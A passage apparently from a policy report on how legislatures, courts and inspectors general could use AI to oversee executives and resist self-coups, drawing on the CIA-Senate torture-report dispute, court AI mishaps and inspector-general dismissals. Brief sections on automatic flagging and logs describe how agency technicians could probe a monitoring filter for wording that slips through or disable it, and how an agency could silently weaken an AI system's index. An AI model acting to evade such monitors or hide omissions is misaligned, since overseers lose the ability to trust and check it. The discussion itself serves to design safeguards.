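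The CIA's inspector general largely agreed with her about the facts. The office's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) concluded that the five employees had accessed the committee's files improperly and that the allegation against the Senate staff had no factual basis. The CIA's search tool had failed to enforce limits on who could see what. Emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), which quotes the inspector general, reports that the Senate staff had told the CIA about the flaw after noticing in November 2012 that the tool was indexing their work. Brennan apologised, and the Justice Department prosecuted nobody.

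The accountability board, led by the former Democratic senator Evan Bayh, disagreed with the inspector general and recommended no discipline. It found that the security office had read only five emails, none of them about substantive matters. It also noted that CIA technicians had often searched the committee's side of the network before, sometimes at the staff's request, and that CIA monitoring had detected two breaches of security rules by Senate staff. Each time the staff logged in, they clicked past a warning that the agency might monitor them and that they had "no expectation of privacy".

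The board reasoned that without signed terms, the computer owner's ordinary rules applied, and those rules allowed monitoring. A Senate aide told PBS that this was one reason nobody faced charges. The board's reasoning matters more for future overseers than the five emails do. The board recommended that any future network shared by two branches begin with a signed agreement on ownership, monitoring and what to do after a suspected breach. That would help, but a committee that suspected the executive of planning a power grab would be unwise to rely on the executive to honor the agreement.

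The same arrangement would be riskier with AI. In 2014 the CIA could learn which files the staff had opened or printed, but had to guess why. If the staff had been using an AI system on the agency's network, the CIA could have learned from their questions whom they suspected, what they thought had happened and which evidence they lacked. An agency could also weaken the system, for example by leaving one set of cables out of its index. The system would still give fluent answers, so the staff would have no reason to look for the missing cables.

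### What the public received

The committee approved the study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favour. In April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to ask the president to declassify the summary. President Barack Obama asked the CIA to lead that review, so the agency had the first say over what the public could read about it. More than six months of argument over redactions followed. On 9 December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full study, which is more than 6,700 pages long, is still classified.

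The public still cannot see some of the evidence, because the CIA has withheld or redacted some of the documents that the summary cites. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia addressed a dispute over CIA documents cited in the summary in *Leopold v. Central Intelligence Agency* in July 2026.

The $40 million figure, which works out at about $6.50 a page, comes from the CIA. Feinstein blamed most of the cost on the leased building and the contractors (Zeleny, 2014, *CIA Also Blamed for $40 Million Cost of Torture Report*), while the CIA blamed the committee's unprecedented demands.

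The summary did lead to a change in the law. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual, and this became law that year, according to the Levin Center's *Congress Investigates the Torture and Mistreatment of War Detainees* (2024). An oversight body's analysis of an executive's secrets can therefore lead to new law, but this law came years after the programme had ended. A committee trying to stop a self-coup could not wait that long.

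### What AI could have shortened

AI could most obviously have helped with the reading. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 115 working years to read 6.2 million pages, so the small staff must have relied heavily on searches. If a page contains 500 tokens and a server can process 20,000 tokens a second, an AI system could go through the whole collection in about 43 hours. It could also build the index that the CIA did not supply and list every document that mentions a given detainee.

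AI would also suit one of the study's central tasks, which was to compare the CIA's own records with 20 of its most prominent claims that harsh interrogation had stopped a plot or led to a capture. Often the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before the harsh treatment began. Much of this work is comparing dates. An AI system could have proposed the relevant cables for all 20 claims within a day, and the staff could then have checked each one against the original.

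| Stage | Length | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining and reading documents, drafting the study | 45 months | Substantially, once documents arrive |
| Waiting for the CIA's response | 6 months | Only if the CIA wanted to reply sooner |
| Revising the study, during the dispute over the search | 9 months | Partly |
| Negotiating what to publish | 8 months | Very little |

About a third of the time passed after the committee had approved the study, and most of that was waiting or bargaining. Even in the first stage, the staff could read only as fast as the CIA released documents. The agency could now screen them much faster by using AI instead of contractors. However, if a model wrongly withheld a document, the committee would see no sign of the mistake, so it should be able to test the screening on documents it already has.

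More computing power would not have restored the videotapes or supplied the interviews. The CIA also kept little information about detainees and interrogations at one of its sites. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House, the Justice Department and its own inspector general. A model that read this information would repeat the errors unless it also had the operational cables that contradicted them. An overseer therefore needs raw records from several offices, because official summaries may all contain the same false statement.

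### Keeping logs of the government's AI use

As agencies hand more work to AI, they could leave much better evidence than the CIA did. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use and giving them the legal status of federal records. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. The written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but a log of instructions and actions would still prove, for example, that an official had asked a model to list judges with unpaid taxes.

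That proof may not exist at present. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the supplier deletes each question and answer once the model has replied. This protects secrets from hackers and the supplier's employees, but it also leaves the supplier unable to check whether an agency is obeying the contract's terms, such as a ban on using the model for mass surveillance.

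Congress could require the agency to keep the log whenever the supplier does not, which would be better than letting suppliers keep military secrets. Auditors could then compare the log with the supplier's bill. If an agency had paid for 900 million tokens in a month but logged only 600 million, someone would have to explain the difference. This check works for online services but not for a model on the agency's own machines, where the supplier may not be counting tokens.

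The Federal Records Act already bars agencies from destroying records without the national archivist's approval. But the archivist and the attorney general, who would have to enforce a new duty to keep records, both serve under the president. A separate law leaves the president's own papers largely under the president's control until the end of the term, so Congress would have to deal with White House AI use separately. A duty to keep records is also not enough by itself, as the CIA showed in 2005 when it destroyed its interrogation tapes over the objections of the White House counsel and the director of national intelligence.

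One safeguard is to make later changes to the log detectable. Each night the agency's computer would calculate a fingerprint of that day's log and send it to a court and a committee. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that contains no secrets and changes completely if anyone alters a single word of the log. If the committee obtained the log a year later, it could recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matched the one sent that night. Fingerprints cannot restore a deleted log or show that an official used an unlogged system, but they would make it much harder to edit a log undetected.

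Logs could also help a leader who planned a self-coup. A civil servant who asks a model whether an order is legal leaves a record of doubt, and a search for such questions would produce a list of people likely to resist. Longview Philanthropy therefore suggests limiting what the logs may be used for and having judges control access. The limits should apply to the agency's leaders as well as outsiders. Technicians with access to the whole network could still get around them, as they did at the CIA, so every search of the logs should leave a record outside the agency.

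### Automatic flagging

Nobody could read all these logs, so Forethought also proposes software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance. Congress would have to specify which body receives the flags, what it may demand and how soon the agency must answer. A committee could hold a hearing or issue a subpoena but could not cancel the agency's order by itself. A court would need a new legal procedure, since nobody would have brought a case.

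The number of false alarms is a serious but perhaps manageable problem. Suppose an agency makes a million AI requests a day and ten of them are abusive. A filter that catches 90 percent of the abuse and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests would produce nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 84 hours a day, which is work for ten or eleven people. One important agency could be staffed at that level, and a second model could remove the most obvious mistakes. Covering the whole government would take a large new organisation.

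Deciding who controls the filter is harder. If the agency writes the rules, it can leave out the abuses it intends to commit. If the committee writes them but the software runs on the agency's computers, the agency's technicians can read them and test which wording gets through. The committee could change the rules often and occasionally have a cleared official make a harmless test request that should trigger a flag. If no flag appeared, the committee would know that the filter had failed or that somebody had switched it off.

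Some misuse will look innocent when each request is viewed alone. An agency might ask for a list of election officials in March, their home addresses in April and their travel plans in October. The filter would need to connect requests across months, so it would have to keep more data and expose more secrets to whoever reviews its alerts. It would also miss anything plotters arranged in person, as some of the South Korean officers did.

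### Cleared staff and secure computers

Members of Congress can receive secrets because of their office, but their staff need security clearances, and a member can do little with a secret without staff. The law lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, who are then in much the same position as a British opposition leader after a secret briefing.

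Congress could guarantee each party a fixed number of cleared analysts, set a deadline for decisions on their clearances and let a panel outside the agency hear appeals. The executive normally runs the background checks, and courts are very reluctant to overrule it on clearances. The CIA's monitoring led to the removal of one Senate staff member from the study's team. The removal may have been justified, but outsiders can't easily tell a real security breach from a pretext for removing a troublesome analyst. A panel with members from both branches would be better placed to judge, though a president might refuse to accept its decisions.

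Secure computers owned by the legislature, like those in O'Keefe's proposed research office, would solve the problem of January 2014 more directly. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told two senators in a July 2014 letter quoted by emptywheel that the executive's monitoring of people with clearances would generally not cover Congress's own classified networks. A committee could run its own model there without anyone from the agency administering the system. It would also need a law requiring agencies to deliver copies of their documents.

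Agencies might still refuse, and the committee would then have to bargain. In 2005 the Justice Department would not let Senator Carl Levin interview an FBI agent who had objected to the military's interrogation methods. Levin blocked the confirmation of a senior Justice Department official for about a year, until the department gave in. The Levin Center's account suggests that persistence works, but a year would be too slow to stop an imminent power grab. Standing access to a few important kinds of record, such as records of domestic troop deployments, would be more useful than a right to ask for anything after suspicion arises.

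### Audits that reveal only the answer

Some disputes over secrecy would be easier to resolve if the overseer did not need to see the documents. Longview Philanthropy wants to fund privacy-preserving audits, in which a program examines secret data and gives the auditor only the result. For example, a committee might ask how many times an agency's AI system had searched for members of Congress, judges or journalists. The committee and the agency would both inspect the program before it ran on the agency's logs. It would return counts, such as 4 searches in January and 310 in September, without naming anyone or revealing the agency's methods.

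A sharp rise would justify a closed hearing, but would prove little by itself because it might have an innocent cause, such as a foreign campaign to hack legislators. A law would have to give the committee the right to run the program on complete data and to see the records behind an alarming result. Without those records, the committee could not check the agency's explanation.

The weak point of this method is that the logs could be incomplete, because an agency that chose which documents to provide in 2009 could now choose which logs to provide. The nightly fingerprints would help, as would planting a known number of test searches to check that the program counts them. The method is also limited to questions that someone thought to ask. The Senate staff found the internal review among millions of pages without looking for it, and a program that counted searches would not have found it.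 Such audits seem best for routine checks, with cleared people reading the full records when the results look wrong.

### When the overseer has secrets

An oversight body's own analysis needs protection too. In April 2014, while the CIA was still reviewing the summary, McClatchy journalists obtained and published a two-page list of the committee's conclusions, according to techyes' *Senate torture report conclusions leaked*. That leak did little obvious harm. But leaking a study of how a president might seize power, and how the committee planned to respond, could show the president which plans to defeat first. It could also ruin an innocent official whose probability of involvement was put at only 5 percent.

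The executive might demand the analysis. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects legislators, and aides who help with their legislative work, from being prosecuted or questioned over that work. The clause gives weaker protection to information held by a telephone or internet company. During leak investigations that began in 2017, the Justice Department obtained communications records, though not the contents of messages, for two members of Congress and 43 staff members. An AI supplier could receive a similar order for a committee's account.

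Secrecy can also shield the overseer from public scrutiny. Congress exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from federal agencies. *Kinnucan v. National Security Agency* (Bress, 2026) explains that courts therefore have to decide whether the act covers a document that Congress has sent to an agency. The Second Circuit (2024) ruled that agencies' copies of the full CIA study still belonged to Congress, so the public could not obtain them.

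The committee's control of the study then let a new majority limit its use. In January 2015 the new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked Obama to return every copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *SSCI Wants Copies of Full Torture Report Returned* suggests that this may have been partly to shield the study from public records requests. Feinstein objected that the government would lose the chance to learn from it. Some agencies had hardly looked at their copies, according to The Intercept's *One Year After the Senate Torture Report* (2015). In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to send theirs back. At least one copy survives in Obama's presidential papers, and judges in cases about Guantánamo prisoners ordered the government to deposit others with their courts.

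If an office warned of power grabs, the party it embarrassed could likewise keep its analysis secret. But publishing everything immediately would expose the office's sources and plans, and analysts who expected every rough guess to appear in the newspapers would stop writing down unwelcome ones. The office's three kinds of material therefore need different rules. Weaknesses in the law can usually be published once the legislature has fixed them. Plans for responding to a power grab should stay secret for as long as they might be useful. Forecasts should stay secret for about a year and then be published together.

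The fingerprint method could make this secrecy more trustworthy. When the office sealed a forecast, it would publish the document's fingerprint, which would reveal nothing about the contents. A year later it would release the forecast, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the office had not rewritten a bad prediction. The office would have to number its forecasts and release all of them, since otherwise it could seal 50 different predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

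In an emergency, a secret warning cannot sway soldiers and officials. A 1976 resolution lets the Senate vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, but it appears never to have done so, and a majority loyal to the president would not use this power. Congress could let the leaders of either party release an unclassified version of a warning without a vote, if it left out sources, names of junior officials and response plans. Some leaders would abuse this power for political advantage, but the office's published record would help voters judge them. Congress could also require a court to keep a sealed copy of the full analysis, so that a later majority could not recall it, and fix a date for deciding whether to open it.

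## Courts: AI for judges and the limits of judicial foresight

Courts are the hardest institutions to equip with AI strategic analysis because judges must remain impartial. A legislative committee can start its own investigation and say what it suspects, whereas judges normally have to wait for a case, hear both sides, and rule on the evidence that the parties present. A court can safely keep a sealed copy of someone else's warning about the president, but if its judges had helped to write the warning, they could hardly give the president a fair hearing afterwards.

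### Why judges wait

US federal courts decide only real disputes. In July 1793 President George Washington's government sent the Supreme Court 29 questions about America's duties as a neutral country in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined to answer because, they said, the Constitution made the branches checks on one another, and judges of the highest court should not settle legal questions outside a case. Federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions ever since. Anyone who sues must also show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. For example, a federal judge who noticed that an emergency law would let the president close polling stations could do nothing until an order was imminent and a voter or candidate sued.

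France's Constitutional Council can review a law before it takes effect. The president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, or any 60 members of one chamber can refer a bill that parliament has passed, so the opposition can usually do it without the majority's help. The Council then has a month to rule, or eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. AI would suit this work well because it could compare the bill with existing emergency laws overnight and list the ways a president might combine them. The Council can raise points that nobody has argued, so it could send the list to the government and the bill's opponents for a response. It could then strike out a dangerous clause, or uphold it only on a narrow reading.

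A French president must consult the Council before taking emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution, though its opinion is not binding. President Charles de Gaulle used the article in April 1961 against a revolt by generals in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within a week, but de Gaulle kept the powers for five months. Since 2008, 60 members of either chamber have been able to ask the Council after 30 days whether the emergency still justifies the powers, and after 60 days the Council examines the question on its own initiative. Deciding whether a danger persists takes some forecasting, so this is one of the few areas where a court could openly use forecasts. But the Council's advance review covers laws, while decrees and appointments, the usual first steps of a self-coup, mostly go to a different court, and only after the president has made them.

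Waiting also protects a court's impartiality. Michigan once let a judge act as a "one-man grand jury" and question witnesses in secret about suspected crimes. One such judge charged two witnesses with contempt, then tried and convicted them. In 1955 the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions, because a judge who took part in the accusation cannot be wholly disinterested in the result. Judges have lately held agencies to a similar standard. Caputo describes the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* as narrowing the cases in which an agency can be both prosecutor and judge.

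Suppose a court's AI system made weekly estimates of how likely the president was to misuse emergency powers, and one week the estimate was 30 percent. Ten days later, the president declared an emergency and opponents sued. The government's lawyers would be arguing against a forecast they had never seen, based on material nobody had tested in court, and the judge could not easily forget it. Even if the ruling were sound, the president could tell the army and the public that the court had decided the case in advance, and many would believe it.

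### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has its own monitoring staff. It runs the country's elections as well as judging disputes about them, so it can act against unlawful campaigning without waiting for a complaint. It began a programme against election disinformation in 2019 and later gave much of the work to a special unit. The unit's staff searched social media for false claims about candidates and voting machines, alerted the platforms, and wrote reports for the court.

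Ten days before the second round of the 2022 presidential election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court gave itself the power to act faster against false claims about the election. It could order a platform to remove them within two hours, or one hour around polling day, and fine the platform at least 100,000 reais (about $19,000) for each hour of delay. The court's president could extend an order to identical posts elsewhere without a new case. The Supreme Court upheld these rules.

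Speed was a reasonable aim, because a false report that voting machines have failed does most of its harm on election day. Critics objected that the same court was finding the offence, ordering the remedy and judging any challenge. Their case grew stronger in August 2024, when the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published leaked messages between aides to Alexandre de Moraes, who had led the electoral court while also serving on the Supreme Court. According to the newspaper, his Supreme Court staff had informally asked the electoral court's unit about 20 times for reports on particular people or posts, for use in Supreme Court inquiries he oversaw. In one exchange, an aide told the head of the unit to use his creativity after he had found only ordinary journalism in a magazine.

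De Moraes replied that the procedures were regular and documented, that prosecutors had taken part, and that the electoral court had the authority to produce such reports. He added that it would have made no sense to send formal letters to himself. This may settle whether he was entitled to the reports, but the conflict remains, because the people under investigation faced a judge whose own staff had chosen what to look for. His remark about letters rather supports the critics, since a formal request normally goes to a second person who can refuse it.

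With current AI, a unit like this could read far more posts and draft reports on far more people, so the temptation to use it for other purposes would grow. A country that wants such monitoring would do better to place it in an election commission that has no judges, or in a legislature's office, since either would have to bring its evidence to court like any other party.

### Caputo's plan for making agencies easier to understand

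AI could also help judges with the old problem of following what expert agencies do, without turning judges into investigators. Caputo calls this problem the "capability-accountability trap", because the expertise that makes an agency capable also makes it harder to hold to account. Oversight fails if outsiders cannot understand the reasons for a decision or work out who was responsible for it.

Judges coped by checking procedure, such as whether the agency had kept a record, given reasons and answered objections, which they could assess without scientific expertise. Agencies learned to write their explanations for judges. Caputo's example is a recent change to a single number, the limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page explanation. The Supreme Court has since tried to make government simpler, for instance by ending judges'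 deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Caputo accepts that the problem is real but thinks this remedy gives up too much expertise. If AI made agencies' work easier to understand, it could stay complex and agencies could still be held accountable.

Caputo thinks AI could help a great deal with routine decisions such as disability claims, and could make the evidence behind technical rules easier to check. But when a decision requires choosing between values, such as privacy and security, AI should in Caputo's view only set out the options and leave the choice to people with democratic authority.

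Three legal tools would support the plan. The first is a dossier on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would record what the system decides, whether an official can overrule it, what data it uses, how often it errs and for which groups, how testers tried to make it fail, who is responsible for it, and every change since its introduction. The dossier would become part of the official record that judges review, so a person who lost a claim could challenge the agency for leaving a known fault out of it.

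The second device covers updates to the model. Agencies could make minor changes freely, but they would have to give notice and an explanation for any change that materially altered the results, the factors behind them or the effect on particular groups. If the new model in effect applied a different rule, the agency would have to follow the same public process as for amending the rule. Caputo suggests running a fixed set of test cases before and after an update to see whether the system's reasoning has changed.

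Under the third, "deference to audit", a judge would ask whether the agency had documented, tested and monitored the model to a set standard, and whether an independent auditor had confirmed this. The judge would not try to evaluate the model directly. If the agency had met both conditions, the court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable, although a challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw. If not, the court would review the decision more sceptically.

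Caputo proposes a query tool for Congress. A database would hold each major rule and its full record, and legislators' staff could question it in ordinary language. They might ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, what alternatives the agency considered, or which words in the law the agency relies on. The tool could also recalculate the agency's conclusion under different assumptions and alert members to rules on subjects they follow. Congress often learns that an agency has stretched a law only when someone sues years later, and the tool could help it find out while the rule is still new. Caputo would have Congress's existing support agencies build and maintain the tool, but concedes that it wouldn't help legislators who don't want the information.

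An obvious objection is that dossiers and audits add to the paperwork Caputo complains about. Caputo answers that the same audit can serve thousands of decisions, so the work of checking should grow more slowly than the complexity of what auditors check. If it grows just as fast, Caputo says, the plan has failed. That is a fair test, but nobody has run it yet. Caputo also expects some officials to approve whatever the system recommends. An auditor could look for officials who never overrule it, or who approve cases faster than anyone could read them.

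### How far the plan reaches

Caputo writes about ordinary administration, such as pollution limits, permits and benefits, and does not present the plan as a defence against a self-coup. The plan works only where an agency has to keep a record. The main law on agency procedure exempts military functions from public comment, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that it does not cover the president. A declaration of martial law or the appointment of a new police chief would come with no dossier for the query tool to search.

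The plan is more useful against a slow power grab that works through routine decisions. Suppose an election agency uses AI to flag voters who may have moved away. It has always flagged about 2 percent in each district, but after an update in August it flags 7 percent in the capital, where the opposition is strong, and still 2 percent in most other places. If the capital has a million voters, another 50,000 will have to prove their address before they can vote. Under Caputo's rules, the agency would have to announce the change, and the dossier would show what had changed and who was responsible for the system. A voter could sue in August rather than find out about the flag at the polling station. The same approach could expose a tax agency that started auditing mostly the president's critics, or a regulator that became slower to renew certain broadcasters' licences, as long as an AI system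 made or shaped the decisions.

Deference to audits could do harm in these cases if the president controls the auditor. Caputo suggests the agencies' own audit units, inspectors general, a technical centre in the Commerce Department, and a review office under the president's budget staff. All of them belong to the executive, whose officials the president can remove more easily since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling. A president could have a loyal office approve the voter-flagging system and then ask judges to presume that it was reasonable. Caputo also suggests the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Judges should probably give no deference on AI used in elections, policing or prosecutions unless an auditor from outside the executive has examined the system.

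### How judges use AI now

Judges mostly use AI for simpler work than this. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a group of early adopters who found it most helpful for administrative jobs, such as planning training events and drafting speeches, although some also used it to summarise long filings. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. More than half of the respondents use AI at least occasionally. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, so the share among all federal judges could be much lower. But even if none of the other 390 used it, at least 11 percent of the sample would be users.

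The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), judges and staff should not delegate decisions to AI, should check everything it produces, and should take extreme care when using it on novel legal questions. Almost all the legal questions raised by a self-coup would be novel. The guidance largely leaves each court to decide which tools its staff may use and for what.

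As a result, practice varies widely. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the 94 federal districts have in effect 94 separate IT departments and no common standards. He helped found a judges-only group whose 325 members ask one another for advice. He also thinks the courts have been "woefully deficient" in training judges and vetting AI products for them, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*. This variety gives some protection against the same failure affecting many courts at once, but much less if most districts subscribe to the same legal research service.

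Some of the risks became public in summer 2025, when two federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented or wrong material. Murph (2026) reports in *Guardrails First* that both judges later acknowledged that their staff had used AI and that the drafts had skipped the usual review. One was Julien Neals in New Jersey, whose intern had used ChatGPT in a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company.

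The other was Henry Wingate, who had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors an appeals court found in that order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, attributed four phrases to the law that were not in it, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity for an early draft, and that the draft had entered the public record by mistake. He replaced the order with a corrected version carrying the original date, removed the first one from the docket and refused to restore it. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist.

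On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled Wingate's later, longer-lasting injunction and gave the case to another judge. At the hearing, one appeals judge had asked whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The appeals court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce it in the meantime (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The plaintiffs, who had done nothing wrong, lost their protection and must argue their case again.

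The same mistake would do far more harm in a constitutional crisis. A president who wanted to ignore a court order could use an imaginary case in it as an excuse, and soldiers deciding whom to obey might reasonably hesitate. Ordinary software could have caught most of Wingate's errors by comparing the parties' names with the docket, the quotations with the law and the citations with a database of real cases. Courts should run such a check on every order before they publish it, whether or not anyone admits to having used AI.

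Some court systems have built their own tools. Brazil's Supreme Court began developing one called Victor with the University of Brasília in 2018. It reads incoming appeals and matches them to legal questions the court has already identified as important. The court said Victor could do in about five seconds a sorting task that took an employee 44 minutes. New Jersey's state courts put a commercial language model inside their own secure network, and the number of users grew from 11 in early 2025 to more than 2,000, according to Law360. An in-house tool keeps judges' questions away from outsiders, but New Jersey still depends on a company for new versions of the model. Victor depends less on a supplier, but it only sorts documents and would not help judges anticipate what a president might do next.

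### Independent advisers for secret cases

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret and approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, can already get expert help without doing its own investigating. It normally hears only from the government, but since 2015 it has had to keep a list of at least five outside advisers eligible for security clearances. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one of them or explain why that would be inappropriate.

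The advisers have made a difference at least once. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were too loose. The court agreed that the rules were unlawful, and an appeals court largely upheld its ruling the next year. The FBI then had to record which searches concerned Americans and, for some searches, write down its reasons before reading the results. An overseer would need records like these to notice a government searching for information about its opponents.

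An adviser can help only if the judge appoints one, and none took part when the FBI obtained four surveillance orders against a former Trump campaign adviser in 2016 and 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. He then sampled 25 other applications, and every one contained facts that were wrong or lacked support in the FBI's files, although the department considered very few of these problems serious. AI is good at tracing each statement in an application to the document that supports it. An adviser with a secure AI system and access to the FBI's files could check an application in an afternoon and give the judge a list of statements without a source.

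Courts could use similar advisers when a president defends an emergency with secret evidence, such as intelligence that the opposition is planning violence. The adviser would test the evidence with an AI system on the court's own computers, and the government would see the adviser's report and could answer it. The people challenging the emergency should get as much of the report as secrecy allows. Ten advisers, each working 150 hours a year at $400 an hour, would cost $600,000 a year. Running an open-weight model of the kind a congressional committee could use would add about $1 million. The total of about $1.6 million is very little for a judiciary that spends more than $8 billion.

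The executive would still decide who got a clearance, and the adviser would still depend on the files the agency handed over. Surveillance court advisers also cannot appeal when a judge rejects their argument. This would matter less in an emergency case, because the challengers could appeal. Judges should choose the advisers in advance for fixed terms, since a president would object to anyone a court picked during a crisis.

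### Rehearsing for an emergency

Judges can prepare for a power grab without predicting that any particular president will attempt one. Most of the preparation concerns the court itself, including who answers the telephone at night, how judges would meet if police closed the building, and what would happen if officials refused to carry out an order. The last question is awkward in the United States because the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department. The rules let a judge appoint someone else to deliver some kinds of order, and a court should know before an emergency whom it would ask.

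South Korea's Constitutional Court fixed a weakness of this kind three days before it would have stopped the court from hearing cases. The law required at least seven of the nine justices to hear a case, and three were due to retire on 17 October 2024 with no successors in place. An official whom the National Assembly had impeached asked the court to suspend the rule, because otherwise her case would stall while she remained suspended from office, and the court agreed. When the Assembly impeached President Yoon that December, the court had only six justices but could start work at once. The problem could have been foreseen from the court's statute and a list of retirement dates. An AI system could search for similar gaps every month without committing a judge to any view of the president. Fixing a gap might still require a lawsuit or a new law.

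AI could also write the material for rehearsals, including a midnight decree, a hurried petition from an opposition party and the government's reply. The country and its leader should be fictional, so that nobody could later accuse the judges of practising against a real person. A rehearsal could test a timetable in which the clerk chooses a judge at random within 15 minutes, the government has 90 minutes to respond, and the judge issues a short written order within four hours. In South Korea, martial law lasted about six hours, while the American judge who suspended the ban on Anthropic did so 17 days after the company sued. The rehearsal would show whether four hours is realistic. It might well not be, because even in a clear case the government needs time to find its evidence and the judge needs time to read it.

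### Analysis that the parties submit

A court can also get strategic analysis from the parties to a case. Candidates challenging an emergency order could file an AI analysis showing how the order would combine with three earlier ones to keep voters from the polls. The government could respond, perhaps with its own analysis. The judge would then read the forecast alongside the objections to it.

For this to be fair, the party would have to disclose the model, the questions, the documents it used and every answer it received. Otherwise it could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted. If a model has a 10 percent chance of giving the desired conclusion each time, a lawyer who asks 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting it at least once. The other side should be able to repeat the analysis with the same material. The government will usually have more computing power than a candidate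 or a small civil rights group, so the court might pay for the repeat analysis when one side has little money.

Federal court rules do not yet deal properly with AI. In August 2025 a judicial committee published a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would cover AI-generated opinions offered without an expert witness who can answer questions about them. By autumn 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider effort to write AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Lawyers had complained about the burden, and nobody could agree on how to define AI. Individual judges can still order disclosure in their own cases.

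A judge cannot always count on one side to catch the other's mistakes. In June 2026 a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had been using AI to argue it (Amir 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). If both sides rely on similar models, they may miss the same weakness in an order. A legislature's research office could help by filing its own analysis of how a president might use the disputed power, since courts often accept written arguments from people who are not parties to a case. The judge would get this analysis without having commissioned it, and the government could reply in public. But the office would have to leave out its secret sources and its plans for responding, which may be the parts that matter most in an emergency.

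## Inspectors general, public auditors and independent monitors

Judges have to wait until somebody sues, but a watchdog can start an inquiry on its own. Deciding where to place the watchdog is hard because each option limits its independence or its access to information. Inspectors general work inside the executive, close to the records, but the president can dismiss them. Public auditors such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) answer to the legislature and have to ask agencies for what they need. Private monitors can publish almost anything they find, but they rarely see secret information.

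### Inspectors general

The idea of independent auditors inside government departments came out of the Watergate scandal (The Washington Times, 2025). They look for waste, fraud and misconduct, can demand the department's records, and report to both its head and Congress. The inspector general's office at the health department employs more than 1,600 people, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*.

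An inspector general can catch a president's misconduct early. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress, but Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee that it existed, and the House impeached Trump that December. The Senate acquitted Trump in February 2020, and he dismissed Atkinson two months later.

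Congress tightened the law in 2022, and a president must now give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving either. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that they included all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet agencies, and that each got the same two-sentence email about "changing priorities". The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025). In 1981, Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired some.

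Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give the required 30 days' notice and dismiss them again. She postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that she was still scheduling the next stage in July 2026, eighteen months after the dismissals. Meanwhile, Trump had nominated replacements, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, at the Labor Department.

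### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By law, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law against Franklin Roosevelt.

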